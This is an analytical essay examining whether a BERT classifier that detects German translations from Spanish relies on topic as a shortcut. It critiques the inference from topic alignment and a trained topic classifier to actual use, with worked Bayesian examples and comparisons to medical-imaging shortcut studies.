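# Whether a BERT classifier can learn topic clusters and whether it uses them as a shortcut

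## The translationese experiments that raised the question

A text classifier is a program that labels a piece of writing, for example as spam or legitimate, praise or complaint, translation or original. Modern classifiers are mostly neural networks that learn from labelled examples. Training rewards them for using any property of the text that helps predict the label, even if it is unrelated to what the label means. If the spam in the examples mostly advertised watches, a network could do well by detecting mentions of watches. Researchers call such a property a shortcut or a spurious correlation. They call relying on one "Clever Hans" behaviour, after a horse that seemed to do sums but was watching its questioner for cues.

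Topic is a likely shortcut for a text classifier, because texts with different labels often differ in subject matter too. Borah, Pylypenko and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Spurious Correlation in Classification*, studied this in a classifier that separates German translations from German originals. In one small part of the study, they trained BERT, a widely used language model, to recognise the topic of a paragraph. It succeeded, and they took this as a reason to assume that a BERT trained to spot translations would also use topic. But the two models are separate and learn different labels, so it isn't obvious that the second uses topic just because the first can recognise it.

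### BERT and fine-tuning

*BERT* (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2018) presented a model trained in two rounds. The first round, pre-training, uses unlabelled text, which for the original model was 800 million words from books and 2.5 billion from the English Wikipedia. The training program picks 15% of the tokens (words or pieces of words) at random and blanks out most of them, and the model has to predict the original tokens from the words on both sides. It also has to tell whether one passage really followed another. After pre-training, the model's parameters (110 million in the smaller version) hold a lot of information about which words go together.

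Fine-tuning is the second round of training. BERT computes a vector for a marker at the start of every input, and the researcher adds a single output layer that turns this vector into a probability for each possible label. Training on labelled examples then adjusts all the parameters, both BERT's and the new layer's. This takes little compute compared with the first round. Devlin and colleagues report that any result in their paper can be replicated in at most an hour on one of Google's specialised chips.

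Only the output layer of the design depends on the task. Fine-tuning can turn the same pre-trained BERT into a translationese classifier, which predicts whether a text is a translation, or a topic classifier, which predicts what the text is about. The two classifiers' weights diverge from the first step of fine-tuning.

### Detecting translations

Translationese refers to the systematic linguistic differences between translated texts and texts first written in the same language. The term goes back to Martin Gellerstam's 1986 work on Swedish novels translated from English. Some of the differences come from the grammar of the source language. Others seem to come from the act of translating, since translators tend to simplify and to spell out what the original left implicit. Professional translators leave only faint traces, but these can still affect how machine translation systems are evaluated.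 *Explaining Translationese* (Amponsah-Kaakyire, Pylypenko et al., 2022) points out that a text that is already a translation is easier to translate again, so a system can look better or worse depending on whether its test set contains translated text.

Researchers used to detect translationese with features they designed by hand from linguistic theory. In *Comparing Feature-Engineering and Feature-Learning Approaches for Multilingual Translationese Classification*, Pylypenko, Amponsah-Kaakyire and colleagues (2021) compared this approach with neural networks on paragraphs from the proceedings of the European Parliament. Their 108 hand-designed features included average word length, the variety of the vocabulary, the frequency of each part of speech, and how predictable the paragraph was to a simple statistical model of word sequences. A support vector machine, a standard classifier from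 before the neural era, used these features to decide whether a paragraph was original or translated, while BERT received only the text.

BERT was the most accurate model in every test. In distinguishing original German from German translated from Spanish, the pair this report focuses on from here, the hand-built features reached 76.2% accuracy and BERT 94.4%. Pylypenko and colleagues report that the neural models' advantage was more than 20 points, while Borah and colleagues later put it at 15 to 20. In the tests with one text language and one source language, the advantage ranges from about 18 to 25 points.

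It was unclear what information in the text gave BERT those extra points. Pylypenko and colleagues checked whether its predictions followed the hand-built features, one feature at a time, on a mixture of languages. They found a statistically significant relation for 56 of the 108 features, but each accounted for so little of the variation that they declined to conclude that BERT had learned the same things. In another test, the BERT trained on translations from Spanish lost 17.8 points on German translated from English, while the BERT trained on translations from English lost only 9.8 on German translated from Spanish. They suggest that the first model relied more on features specific to its language pair. A model that relied on Spanish subject matter would show the same kind of drop.

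### Place names among the heaviest words

Amponsah-Kaakyire and colleagues took up the puzzle a year later, on the German–Spanish data. They first tested whether BERT's lead came from its features or from a better way of classifying with them, by swapping features between the two systems. The support vector machine scored 73.2% with hand-built features and 92.0% with BERT's internal vector as its input, almost the same as BERT itself (92.2%). The BERT architecture scored only 72.8% when given the hand-built features. So the lead came from the features BERT extracted from the text.

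To see what that was, they used integrated gradients, a method from Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*. It scores how much each part of an input contributed to a network's output. The user picks a baseline input that stands for the absence of content, and the method moves in a straight line from this baseline to the real input, adding up along the way how strongly the output responds to each component. For component *i* of an input *x*, with baseline *x′* and network output *F*, the score is

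$$\text{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

The scores for all components add up to *F*(*x*) − *F*(*x′*), the total change in output between baseline and input, so each score is a share of that change. A word enters BERT as a long vector, so Amponsah-Kaakyire and colleagues averaged the scores across each vector to get one score per word. Their baseline was the vector of the filler token that pads short texts to a standard length. The method has exposed spurious correlations before. When Sundararajan and colleagues applied it to a network that classified questions by the type of answer they required, they found that the name "charles" pushed the network towards the yes/no type.

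Here, O means German originals and T means German translated from Spanish. Amponsah-Kaakyire and colleagues found "nicaragua" (0.55), "bilbao" (0.53) and "colombia" (0.51) among the twenty words with the highest average scores towards T in the standard pre-trained BERT. The words scoring towards O included "stuttgart" (0.22). They also built a second BERT with no general pre-training, which they first trained to predict the 108 hand-built features and then fine-tuned on O and T. Its highest-scoring words for T included "spanien", "barcelona" and "spanischen". Borah and colleagues illustrate the finding with "Spanien" and "Barcelona", so their examples come from this second model, not the standard one. A place name like "Bilbao" is not a trace of translation, because a German original about Bilbao would contain it too.

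The rest of the list is mixed. The top word for T was "entstand" ("arose"), with "sagte" ("said") and "entdeckte" ("discovered") close behind. These verbs are in the simple past, which is more common in written German than in spoken German. Amponsah-Kaakyire and colleagues suggest that translators working on Spanish speeches chose the form more typical of writing, in which case the verbs are real translationese. Nouns such as "virus" look like topics that happened to come up for debate. The semicolon scored highly for T and the bullet point for O. Both may be accidents of the data, though the semicolon could instead reflect a Spanish habit of joining clauses that carried over into the translation.

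They concluded only that at least part of BERT's accuracy rests on topic differences and other spurious cues. A ranking like this can't establish how large that part is. The scores appear to be averages over a word's occurrences, so a word that appears in only a few paragraphs can rank near the top, and "bilbao" may have changed very few classifications. Integrated gradients also don't account for interactions between words, as Sundararajan and colleagues acknowledge.

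### Sorting the paragraphs into topics

Borah and colleagues, whose team overlaps with the earlier two, wanted to measure the problem. They used the same corpus of about 42,000 German paragraphs from Europarl, a collection of European Parliament proceedings. Half the paragraphs are O and half are T, and the average length is 80 tokens. The corpus stops before 2004 because for later texts it is often unclear whether the supposed Spanish original was itself a translation. Both halves come from the same parliament, so their genre and style are similar, but their subject matter may differ. For example, Spanish-speaking members may mention Spain and Latin America more often.

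These paragraphs had no topic labels, so Borah and colleagues used two topic models, which sort texts into groups without needing them.

The older one is latent Dirichlet allocation, or LDA. In *Latent Dirichlet Allocation*, Blei, Ng and Jordan (2003) start from a deliberately simple model of how documents are produced. A topic is a probability distribution over the vocabulary; one topic might favour "fleet" and "quota", another "inflation" and "bank". Each document has its own mixture of topics, say 70% fisheries and 30% monetary policy. The model generates each word by randomly picking a topic from the mixture and then a word from that topic. Fitting the model means estimating, from the words alone, which topics and mixtures would make those words likely. The model ignores word order, and the user has to fix the number of topics beforehand. The resulting topics are word distributions without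 names, and Blei and colleagues claim only that they are useful for describing such distributions.

The newer model is BERTopic. Grootendorst (2022), in *BERTopic*, builds it from separate stages:

1. A pre-trained language model turns each document into a vector, such that documents with similar meanings get vectors that lie close together.
2. A second algorithm squeezes the vectors into fewer dimensions, because distances become uninformative when there are very many.
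3. A clustering algorithm looks for dense regions among the points and treats stray documents as outliers.
4. A word-counting formula picks out the words that are frequent in one cluster and rare in the others, to describe what the cluster is about.

BERTopic finds the number of clusters itself. It assumes that each document has one topic, which Grootendorst lists as one of its weaknesses. For the first stage, Borah and colleagues chose a German–English model related to BERT.

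With both models, Borah and colleagues assigned each paragraph its single most probable topic, and paragraphs with the same topic form a topic cluster. For LDA, this discards the mixture of topics, so a paragraph that is 45% about trade and 40% about fisheries counts only as a trade paragraph. The clusters are also less specific than the place names in the 2022 work. Borah and colleagues saw little sign of geography in the LDA topics, though BERTopic produced several geographic ones, including one about Turkey and one about Cuba.

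### How far the clusters line up with O and T

If one cluster held only originals and another only translations, knowing the cluster would be as good as knowing the label. If every cluster were half and half, it would be worthless. The measure that Borah and colleagues call alignment places a set of clusters between these extremes. For a single cluster *c* it is the share of paragraphs that carry the cluster's majority label:

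$$\text{align}(c) = \frac{\max\big(|c \cap O|,\ |c \cap T|\big)}{|c|}$$

The alignment of the whole set is the average over clusters, with each cluster weighted by its size. If *N* is the number of paragraphs in the data, the cluster sizes cancel and a simple count remains:

$$\text{alignment} = \sum_{c} \frac{|c|}{N}\,\text{align}(c) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{c} \max\big(|c \cap O|,\ |c \cap T|\big)$$

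Suppose there are 100 paragraphs, 50 O and 50 T, in three clusters. The first has 30 O and 10 T, so its alignment is 30/40 = 0.75. The second has 14 O and 26 T, so its alignment is 26/40 = 0.65. The third has 6 O and 14 T, so its alignment is 14/20 = 0.70. The average weighted by cluster size is 0.4 × 0.75 + 0.4 × 0.65 + 0.2 × 0.70 = 0.70, which is also the total of the majorities divided by the number of paragraphs, (30 + 26 + 14)/100. A cluster's alignment depends only on the share held by its majority class, whichever class that is. With equal numbers of O and T, the weighted average ranges from 0.5 to 1. Borah and colleagues show that it is identical to purity, an established measure of how well a clustering matches a set of known classes.

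Borah and colleagues ran LDA with 2, 5, 10, 20, 30, 50, 100, 200, 300, 400 and 500 topics. BERTopic produced 207 topics, a number that changes slightly from run to run. Alignment ranged from 0.55 to 0.62. The best LDA values, 0.611 to 0.618, came with 10, 20 and 30 topics, and BERTopic had the highest value at 0.62. They propose using that figure as a "topic floor", a baseline for translationese classifiers in place of the 0.5 expected by chance. The BERT classifiers score 0.9 and above, well over this baseline.

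### Training BERT on the topics

Alignment is a property of the data and doesn't depend on any classifier. Borah and colleagues state that an alignment of 0.62 neither proves nor rules out that a translationese classifier uses topic. In what they call a sanity check, they fine-tuned a pre-trained BERT to predict each paragraph's topic cluster. They split the paragraphs into training and test sets in about the same proportions as for O and T. An appendix gives the accuracy of always guessing the largest cluster.

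| Clusters to predict | Accuracy of BERT | Always guessing the largest cluster |
|---|---|---|
| LDA, 2 topics | 0.83 | 0.50 |
| LDA, 10 topics | 0.64 | 0.18 |
| LDA, 20 topics | 0.42 | 0.13 |
| LDA, 30 topics | 0.44 | 0.11 |
| BERTopic, 207 topics | 0.57 | 0.002 |

The last baseline can't be right, because the largest of 207 clusters must hold at least 1/207 of the paragraphs (about 0.005), and will hold much more if their sizes vary widely. In the four LDA rows, BERT does far better than guessing. It does better with 30 LDA topics than with 20, and better still with BERTopic's 207 clusters, so how hard the clusters are to learn doesn't depend only on their number.

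From these figures Borah and colleagues move to the translationese classifier. Given how well BERT picks up patterns in data, they write, it is "prudent to assume" that it will be sensitive to topic signals that line up with O and T, and will use them. A little further on they describe their position as resting on "very good reasons (but no proof)". They also allow that some clusters may owe their lean towards O or T to words that are real traces of translation. (The other half of their paper masks names in the texts and measures what this does to accuracy, which is a more direct kind of test.)

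The BERT in the table was trained solely to predict topic, and every training paragraph came with a topic label. The translationese classifier received only the labels O and T, which were only loosely correlated with topic. Its training paragraphs also contained any traces the translators had left, which may have predicted O and T better than topic did. How much evidence, if any, does the first model's success provide that the second uses topic?

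## Five claims about topic, and the step from "can learn" to "uses"

People can mean at least five different things when they say that topic matters to a translationese classifier. Defining each one first makes it easier to judge which of them the topic classifier's success supports.

- Topic is *aligned* with the label if the topic clusters have an alignment above 0.5. This is a claim about the data.
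- Topic is *learnable* if a model trained with topic clusters as its labels can predict the clusters of paragraphs it has never seen. This is a claim about a topic classifier.
- The translationese classifier *encodes* topic if a probe can read topic from its internal states. A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on the internal states of another model, whose own weights they keep frozen.
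- The translationese classifier *uses* topic if its output changes when someone changes the topic of a paragraph and holds everything else fixed.
- Topic is a *shortcut* for the translationese classifier if the classifier came to use it because it correlated with O and T in training, although topic isn't what researchers want those labels to measure.

Researchers can establish alignment by counting, and learnability by training a topic classifier. To show that the translationese classifier encodes topic, they have to look at its internal states. To show that it uses topic, they have to intervene on the text, because use is a causal claim. *Causal Inference in Natural Language Processing* (2021) describes "invariance tests" of this kind, which change a property that should make no difference to the label and check whether the prediction changes. Calling topic a shortcut adds the claim that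 the same BERT would use topic less, or not at all, if it were fine-tuned on data with O and T spread evenly over the topics. *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks* (2025) similarly measures shortcut learning in image networks by comparing networks trained on skewed data with networks trained on clean data.

### Where one claim holds and the next fails

**Aligned but not learnable.** Suppose someone ignores the texts and sorts the 42,000 paragraphs into random pairs. About half the pairs will contain two paragraphs with the same label, for an alignment of 1. The rest will contain one O and one T, for an alignment of 0.5. The overall alignment is about 0.75, higher than anything Borah and colleagues found with real topics. But no model could predict which pair a new paragraph belongs to, because nothing in the text determines it. A large network could memorise the pairs,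 but that would help it only on the training examples. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, use the term "overfitting features" for features that fail on new examples in this way.

**Learnable but not encoded.** The clearest figures come from medicine. In *Detecting Shortcut Learning for Fair Medical AI using Shortcut Testing*, Brown, Tomasev and colleagues (2022) trained a network to estimate patients' ages from chest X-rays, and it was off by 6.4 years on average. They also trained networks to detect effusion, a build-up of fluid around the lungs, then froze them and trained probes to predict age from the second-to-last layer. The probes were off by 11.9 years on average, not much better than the 13.6 years from guessing the average age every time. So networks can learn to estimate age from X-rays quite well, but those trained to detect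 effusion held only a little information about it. When Brown and colleagues also trained the effusion networks to suppress age, the probes' error rose almost to 13.6 years.

**A classifier can encode topic without using it.** BERT's final vector has 768 components, which the output layer combines into one score for O and one for T. Only the difference between the scores affects the output, and that difference is a single weighted sum of the components. The vector can vary with topic in many ways that don't change this sum, and a probe would still detect that variation.

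Brown and colleagues saw something close to this in practice. They trained networks to detect effusion on two altered versions of their data. In one, patients with effusion were on average 11.2 years older than those without it, and in the other the age difference was removed. They compared networks from both groups that encoded age about equally well, with probe errors between 8.5 and 9.5 years. Performance varied with age by 47% per decade in the networks trained on the skewed data, and by 1.6% in those trained on the balanced data. Uneven performance is only an indirect sign of use, since a network could use age and still be equally accurate for everyone. But the amount of encoding can't explain the difference, because it was about the same in both groups.

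**Used but not a shortcut.** *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (Joshi, Pan and He, 2022) gives the example of negation words in a task where a model decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. "Not" is unusually common in the contradictions, so researchers often list it among the spurious features. But the task can't be done without paying attention to "not", because removing it often changes the right answer. The mistake would be to answer "contradiction" whenever "not" appears.

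Topic could matter in a similar way when detecting translations. Suppose the simple past is a trace of translation in a speech about fishing quotas but normal in any German text about history. A good classifier would then have to use topic to weigh the verbs correctly. It would do so even if the training data had equal numbers of O and T paragraphs on every topic, so a correlation between topic and label wouldn't be the reason.

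### The inference from one classifier to the other

The inference from the topic classifier to the translationese classifier has three premises:

1. Topic predicts the label.
2. BERT can learn topic.
3. Training makes a model adopt any learnable cue that lowers the loss.
4. So the translationese classifier uses topic.

The loss is the penalty that training reduces. For a classifier, it is usually the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct label, averaged over the examples. Borah and colleagues report evidence for the first two premises. They never state the third and may not hold it in such a strong form, but their conclusion doesn't follow from their results without something like it.

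**Topic predicts the label.** This is true of the data, but 0.62 is how well topic predicts the label on its own. A cue lowers the loss only if it adds something to the other cues the model has. Tanaka, Tanaka and Hatanaka (2026), in *Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection*, build this condition into their definition of a spurious feature. Their subject is the choice of optimisation algorithms, but the definition carries over. Write *Y* for the label, *S* for the target signal (here, the linguistic traces of translation) and *K* for the topic. Then *K* is spurious if

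$$P(Y \mid S, K) \neq P(Y \mid S)\ \text{ in training,} \qquad P(Y \mid S, K) = P(Y \mid S)\ \text{ in deployment.}$$

Alignment alone doesn't establish the inequality. A cluster may lean towards T only because its paragraphs share a verb form that translators favour. Once the classifier detects the verb form, the cluster adds no information. Other clusters probably do add information, since a paragraph about Bilbao is more likely to come from a Spanish speaker however the translator worded it. The alignment figure doesn't separate the two kinds of cluster.

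**BERT can learn topic.** It can do so when topic is the training label, but learning topic as a by-product of learning O and T may be much harder, as learning age was for the X-ray networks. When Brown and colleagues widened the age gap between patients with and without effusion from about 3 years to 11.2, the probes' error in predicting age fell from about 12 years to 9.2, although age was no easier to see in any one X-ray. So the strength of a feature's correlation with the label affects how much a network learns about that feature. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) also reports that a shortcut is easier to learn when it correlates more strongly with the true label. An alignment of 0.62 is a fairly weak correlation.

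**Training makes a model adopt any learnable cue that lowers the loss.** The step from "can learn" to "uses" depends mostly on this claim, which is false if taken literally. Fine-tuning is short and may not find every cue that would help. Geirhos and colleagues note that the usual loss function encourages networks to stop learning once they have found a simple predictor. They also mention a parallel in animals called blocking, in which an animal that has learned that a light predicts food may fail to learn that a second cue predicts it just as well. If BERT learned to use the traces of translation early in fine-tuning, they could block topic in a similar way. Topic could also block the traces, but this seems less likely to last, because a classifier that relied on topic alone would still get 38% of the paragraphs wrong.

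A weaker version of the premise is plausible, namely that training often makes a model rely on a cue that is easy to extract and adds information. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) even found networks relying more on an easy cue than on a more reliable one. *Spurious Tool Use* (2026) describes AI agents trained to answer factual questions with a web search and mathematical ones by running code. In training, the factual questions came with a particular piece of formatting. When the experimenters later added this formatting to a mathematical question, the agent ran a web search. It had learned to rely on the formatting even though the questions themselves made it clear enough which tool to use. However, the formatting appears to have been tied to the factual questions much more closely than topic is tied to O and T.

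The premises about alignment and learnability can both hold when there is no sign of a shortcut. Brown and colleagues tested a model that recognises skin conditions, including acne. Patients with acne were on average 18.6 years younger than the others, so age was strongly predictive. A network trained to estimate age could do so to within 7.3 years, so age was also learnable. The skin model itself encoded age, with a probe error of 9.6 years against 13.3 for guessing the average. It was also less sensitive to acne in older patients, as it would be if it used age as a shortcut. But when Brown and colleagues varied how much age information the model held, this unevenness didn't change systematically (correlation −0.18, *p* = 0.07). The *p*-value is close to the usual threshold for significance, and the test looked at fairness across ages, so it could have missed other ways of using age. Still,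 the experiment didn't support inferring a shortcut from the first two premises.

The weaker premise supports only a weaker conclusion, that the translationese classifier probably uses topic to some extent. The topic classifier's success mainly removes an objection to this conclusion. If BERT had failed to learn the topics even with a topic label on every paragraph, it would be hard to believe that it picked them up without topic labels. The success is only weak evidence that the translationese classifier uses topic, although a failure would have been strong evidence that it doesn't.

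### What an ideal classifier would do with topic

Even a classifier that makes the best possible use of topic might show it in only some of its outputs. Suppose there are equal numbers of O and T paragraphs and just two signals, each of which points to either O or T. The target signal is right 90% of the time, and the topic cue is right 62% of the time. Within each label, the two are independent, so the topic cue is right just as often when the target signal is right as when it is wrong.

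Suppose the target signal points to T. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the paragraph really is T depends on where topic points:

$$P(T \mid \text{topic points to } T) = \frac{0.90 \times 0.62}{0.90 \times 0.62 + 0.10 \times 0.38} = \frac{0.558}{0.596} \approx 0.94$$

$$P(T \mid \text{topic points to } O) = \frac{0.90 \times 0.38}{0.90 \times 0.38 + 0.10 \times 0.62} = \frac{0.342}{0.404} \approx 0.85$$

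Both values are far above 0.5, so the best possible classifier answers T either way. The same holds with O and T swapped. The classifier always follows the target signal, so it is right 90% of the time, the same as without topic. Its confidence does vary with topic, between about 0.85 and 0.94. The only training benefit of using topic here is a drop in average loss of about 3%, from 0.325 to 0.315.

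Real traces of translation vary in strength, so a more realistic target signal is a score *z*. Suppose *z* is normally distributed with standard deviation 1, and its mean is *μ* for T paragraphs and −*μ* for O paragraphs. A classifier that answers T whenever *z* is positive is right with probability Φ(*μ*), where Φ is the cumulative standard normal distribution. For 90% accuracy, *μ* has to be 1.28.

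The ideal classifier adds up the evidence on a logarithmic scale and answers T when the total is positive:

$$\log \frac{P(T \mid z, \text{topic})}{P(O \mid z, \text{topic})} = 2\mu z \pm \log\frac{0.62}{0.38} \approx 2.56\,z \pm 0.49$$

The sign is plus if topic points to T and minus if it points to O. Topic therefore moves the dividing line from *z* = 0 to *z* = −0.19 or *z* = +0.19, so it can change the decision when the target signal is weak.

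This helps on agreeing paragraphs, whose label is the majority label in their topic cluster, and hurts on conflicting paragraphs, whose label is the minority one. Accuracy is Φ(1.28 + 0.19) ≈ 0.93 on the first group and Φ(1.28 − 0.19) ≈ 0.86 on the second. Since 62% of the paragraphs are agreeing, overall accuracy is 0.904. In every 1,000 paragraphs, using topic corrects about 18 decisions and introduces about 14 errors.

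| Ideal classifier | Yes-or-no target signal | Graded target signal |
|---|---|---|
| Does topic change the probability? | Yes, between 0.85 and 0.94 | Yes |
| Decisions that topic changes | None | About 3% |
| Overall accuracy without topic | 0.900 | 0.900 |
| Overall accuracy with topic | 0.900 | 0.904 |
| Accuracy on agreeing paragraphs | 0.90 | 0.93 |
| Accuracy on conflicting paragraphs | 0.90 | 0.86 |

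So a claim that a classifier uses topic has to specify whether it is about the probability, the decision or the accuracy. In the yes-or-no case, topic affects only the probability. In the graded case, overall accuracy with and without topic differs by 0.004, which is about the standard error of a single accuracy figure on a test set of 6,000 paragraphs. A researcher who compared only those two figures might well conclude that the classifier ignores topic, but comparing agreeing with conflicting paragraphs would show a gap of seven points in the same classifier.

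A gap of that size doesn't show that the classifier relies on topic too much, either, because with these two signals no classifier could be more accurate than this one on data like the training data. Hermann and colleagues faced the same problem in their artificial datasets, where the main cue was also right 90% of the time. They define a model's shortcut bias as its reliance on the weaker cue minus an ideal classifier's reliance on it. For real paragraphs, nobody knows how much an ideal classifier would rely on topic, because nobody can list all the signals in the text.

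### When topic counts as spurious

Using topic to gain accuracy is a mistake only if the classifier was meant to use something else. Geirhos and colleagues define a shortcut as a rule that works on new examples from the same source as the training data but fails on examples from elsewhere, where the intended rule still works. Their example is a small network trained to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In training, stars were always at the top right or bottom left and moons in the other two corners, and the network learned to classify them by position. Shape would have worked equally well, and so would the number of white pixels, because the moons were smaller. Geirhos and colleagues accept that the intended rule is "in the eye of the beholder". The labels O and T also leave the intended rule open, because they record only which paragraphs are translations, not what a classifier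 may use to identify them.

Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, argues that correlation with the label is the wrong test for whether a single feature is spurious. That test would let us define spurious features without referring to intentions. In his toy example, reviewers tend to praise pizza and complain about sushi. The word "pizza" then predicts a positive review, but replacing it with "sushi" wouldn't make the review negative. "Pizza" predicts the sentiment correctly with probability (1 + α)/2, where α sets the strength of the link. With α = 0.24 this is 0.62, the same as the topic floor.

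"Delicious" also predicts a positive review, but changing it can change the sentiment. A negation can be equally common in positive and negative reviews, so that it predicts nothing on its own, even though adding one to a sentence reverses its meaning. The correlation to worry about is the first kind, where changing the word doesn't change the sentiment, and recognising it requires knowing how the texts and labels came about. Eisenstein concludes that nobody can define spuriousness meaningfully without such knowledge.

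For translations, the relevant knowledge is fairly clear. Whether a text was translated affects how it reads, whereas in the restaurant example the text determines the label. Eisenstein points out that when the label affects the text, one can reverse the test and ask which features of the text would change with the label. If a member of parliament had given a speech in German instead of Spanish, the German text would have the same topic but no traces of translation. Topic is therefore spurious on this test, and it is correlated with the label because both depend on who was speaking.

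*Translationese as a Rational Response to Translation Task Difficulty* (2026) defines translationese relative to comparable untranslated texts. A speech about Bilbao and one about Stuttgart aren't comparable in the relevant sense. On this definition too, a linguist who wants to know what translation does to German should treat topic as a nuisance, even where it predicts the label very well.

An archivist who only wants to sort more paragraphs from the same parliament has no such reason. If Spanish members keep talking about Spain, topic is legitimate evidence. Brown and colleagues make a similar allowance in medicine. Breast cancer is more common in women, so a model that ignores sex may diagnose it less well. That changes for the archivist once the classifier has to work on other texts. In the graded example, the ideal classifier gains 0.4 percentage points of accuracy from topic on data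 like the training data. If topic and label are unrelated in the new texts, its accuracy is 0.896, compared with 0.900 if it ignored topic. If topic points to the wrong label 62% of the time, its accuracy falls to 0.888.

Researchers often leave the purpose unstated. Bell and Wang (2024), in *The Pragmatic Frames of Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning*, read 287 papers to see why researchers call a correlation spurious. In 126 papers the reason was that the correlation wouldn't hold on new data, and in 104 that it was irrelevant to the task. Only 12 used a causal definition. Bell and Wang add that researchers rarely specify which new data they mean, although every correlation fails on some conceivable dataset. The linguist objects to topic because it is irrelevant, while the archivist would object that it might not hold on new data, so the same evidence may not settle the matter for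 both.

### Assuming use as a precaution

Borah and colleagues call it prudent to assume that BERT uses topic, which is easier to defend as advice than as a finding. Geirhos and colleagues similarly adapt a rule that the psychologist Lloyd Morgan proposed for animal behaviour, and advise against crediting a model with a high-level ability when shortcut learning is an adequate explanation. This puts the burden of proof on anyone who claims that a classifier detects translationese. It is also safer to assume that BERT uses topic. If the assumption is wrong, researchers waste some effort on extra checks, but if BERT does use topic and nobody checks, linguists may publish facts about parliamentary debates as facts about translation.

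I think that is enough to justify the checks.

This default is too weak to justify believing that the classifier uses topic, because it would apply equally to sentence length, punctuation or any other property that might line up with O and T. It also doesn't show how much topic contributes. Topic clusters that predict the label 62% of the time can't adequately explain a classifier that is right more than 90% of the time, although narrower cues such as place names may predict the label better.

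The precaution becomes risky when researchers go beyond checking and remove topic from the classifier or its data. Joshi and colleagues found that performance dropped significantly when they removed a feature the task requires, such as negation, from a model's internal representation. If some topic clusters lean toward one class because of real traces of translation, or if the classifier needs topic to interpret those traces, removing topic would damage the ability the researchers wanted to protect.

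## What topic alignment and a trained topic classifier each show

Borah and colleagues measured an alignment of 0.62 between the topic clusters and the labels O and T, and found that BERT can be trained to predict the clusters. Neither result involves the translationese classifier. They still put some limits on what that classifier could be doing, but looser ones than a reader might assume from the figures.

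### Guessing from the cluster number

Alignment is the highest accuracy possible when guessing whether each paragraph is O or T from its topic cluster alone. The best strategy is to always guess the cluster's majority label. With BERTopic's clusters, this gives 62% accuracy, 12 points above chance.

Borah and colleagues call 0.62 an upper bound on how well topic may predict O and T. This is correct for a classifier given only each paragraph's BERTopic cluster number, because it must give the same answer for every paragraph in a cluster and so can at best get the majority class in each cluster right.

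But a model that reads the paragraph can use more than the cluster number. Suppose a cluster about regional funding has 100 O and 100 T paragraphs, for an alignment of 0.5. If 90 of the O paragraphs are about German regions and 90 of the T paragraphs are about Spanish ones, a model that uses the region will be right 90% of the time. Splitting a cluster often raises the alignment and can never lower it, because each part gets its own majority.

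In *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines*, Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019) found a real case of this in natural language inference. In this task, which appeared in the earlier example about negation, a model decides whether one sentence (the hypothesis) follows from another (the premise). They trained a BERT-based classifier on the hypotheses alone, which should have made the task impossible. It was right 70.1% of the time, because the people who wrote the hypotheses had left patterns in them. Researchers call such a model a partial-input baseline. The topic floor is similar, since it also measures how well part of the information in a text predicts the label.

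Feng and colleagues then gave the model one more word, the last noun of the premise. This word is useless to a human reader, but accuracy rose to 74.6%. The model now solved 15% of the examples it had got wrong with the hypothesis alone. So the 70.1% was a limit for the hypothesis alone, not for partial inputs in general.

They also built an artificial dataset in which the premise and hypothesis each contain a code word. Neither word predicts the label alone, but the two together determine it. Topic could combine with other properties in the same way. Suppose German members talked about Turkey mostly in 1999 and Spanish members mostly in 2003. A Turkey cluster might then be half O and half T, and the year alone might not predict the label either, but a classifier that used both topic and year would do well on these paragraphs.

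Training a classifier on only the nouns and names in each O and T paragraph would give a better estimate of how well subject matter predicts the label. I expect it would score above 0.62 on unseen paragraphs because there are so many Spanish place names, although a translator's choice of nouns can also be a trace of translation.

The average also conceals how the information is spread over the paragraphs. An alignment of 0.62 could mean that every cluster leans 62 to 38. It could also mean that 24% of the paragraphs are in clusters made up entirely of O or entirely of T, while the other clusters are evenly split (0.24 × 1 + 0.76 × 0.5 = 0.62). Mutual information, which measures how much the cluster reduces the uncertainty about the label, is very different in the two cases. With equal numbers of O and T, the uncertainty at the start is 1 bit. If *H*(0.62) is the uncertainty left when the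 odds are 62 to 38, the reductions are

$$1 - H(0.62) \approx 0.04 \text{ bits} \qquad \text{and} \qquad 0.24 \times 1 + 0.76 \times 0 = 0.24 \text{ bits}$$

In the second case, training would reward using topic about six times as much (when topic is the only cue), and a classifier could rely on it for a quarter of the paragraphs without making a mistake. Borah and colleagues say in a footnote that they chose alignment for its simplicity, and that they could have designed an entropy-based measure or used LDA's topic probabilities instead. Publishing each cluster's alignment and size would be enough to tell the two cases apart.

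### How much alignment luck produces

Another problem with alignment as a baseline is that meaningless clusters also score above 0.5. Stanford NLP's textbook chapter *Evaluation of clustering* warns that high purity (the standard name for alignment) is easy to reach with many clusters, and that purity is 1 when every document has its own cluster. The random pairs of paragraphs in the earlier example score 0.75.

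The effect is smaller for large clusters but doesn't vanish. Take a cluster of *m* paragraphs and toss a coin for each label. The number of O labels will be *m*/2 on average, with a standard deviation of √*m*/2. It will rarely be exactly *m*/2, and alignment counts a departure in either direction as a majority. A normally distributed quantity is on average about 0.8 standard deviations from its mean, so

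$$\text{expected alignment} \approx 0.5 + \frac{1}{m}\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi}}\cdot\frac{\sqrt{m}}{2} \approx 0.5 + \frac{0.4}{\sqrt{m}}$$

The training, development and test sets of Borah and colleagues add up to 42,260 paragraphs. If the clusters were all the same size, luck alone would give these values:

| Number of clusters | Paragraphs in each | Alignment expected from random labels |
|---|---|---|
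| 2 | 21,130 | 0.503 |
| 10 | 4,226 | 0.506 |
| 30 | 1,409 | 0.511 |
| 207 | 204 | 0.528 |
| 500 | 85 | 0.543 |

For a given number of clusters, unequal sizes lower the value somewhat. The result also barely changes from one set of coin tosses to the next (standard deviation about 0.0015), so chance in the coin tosses can't explain an alignment of 0.62.

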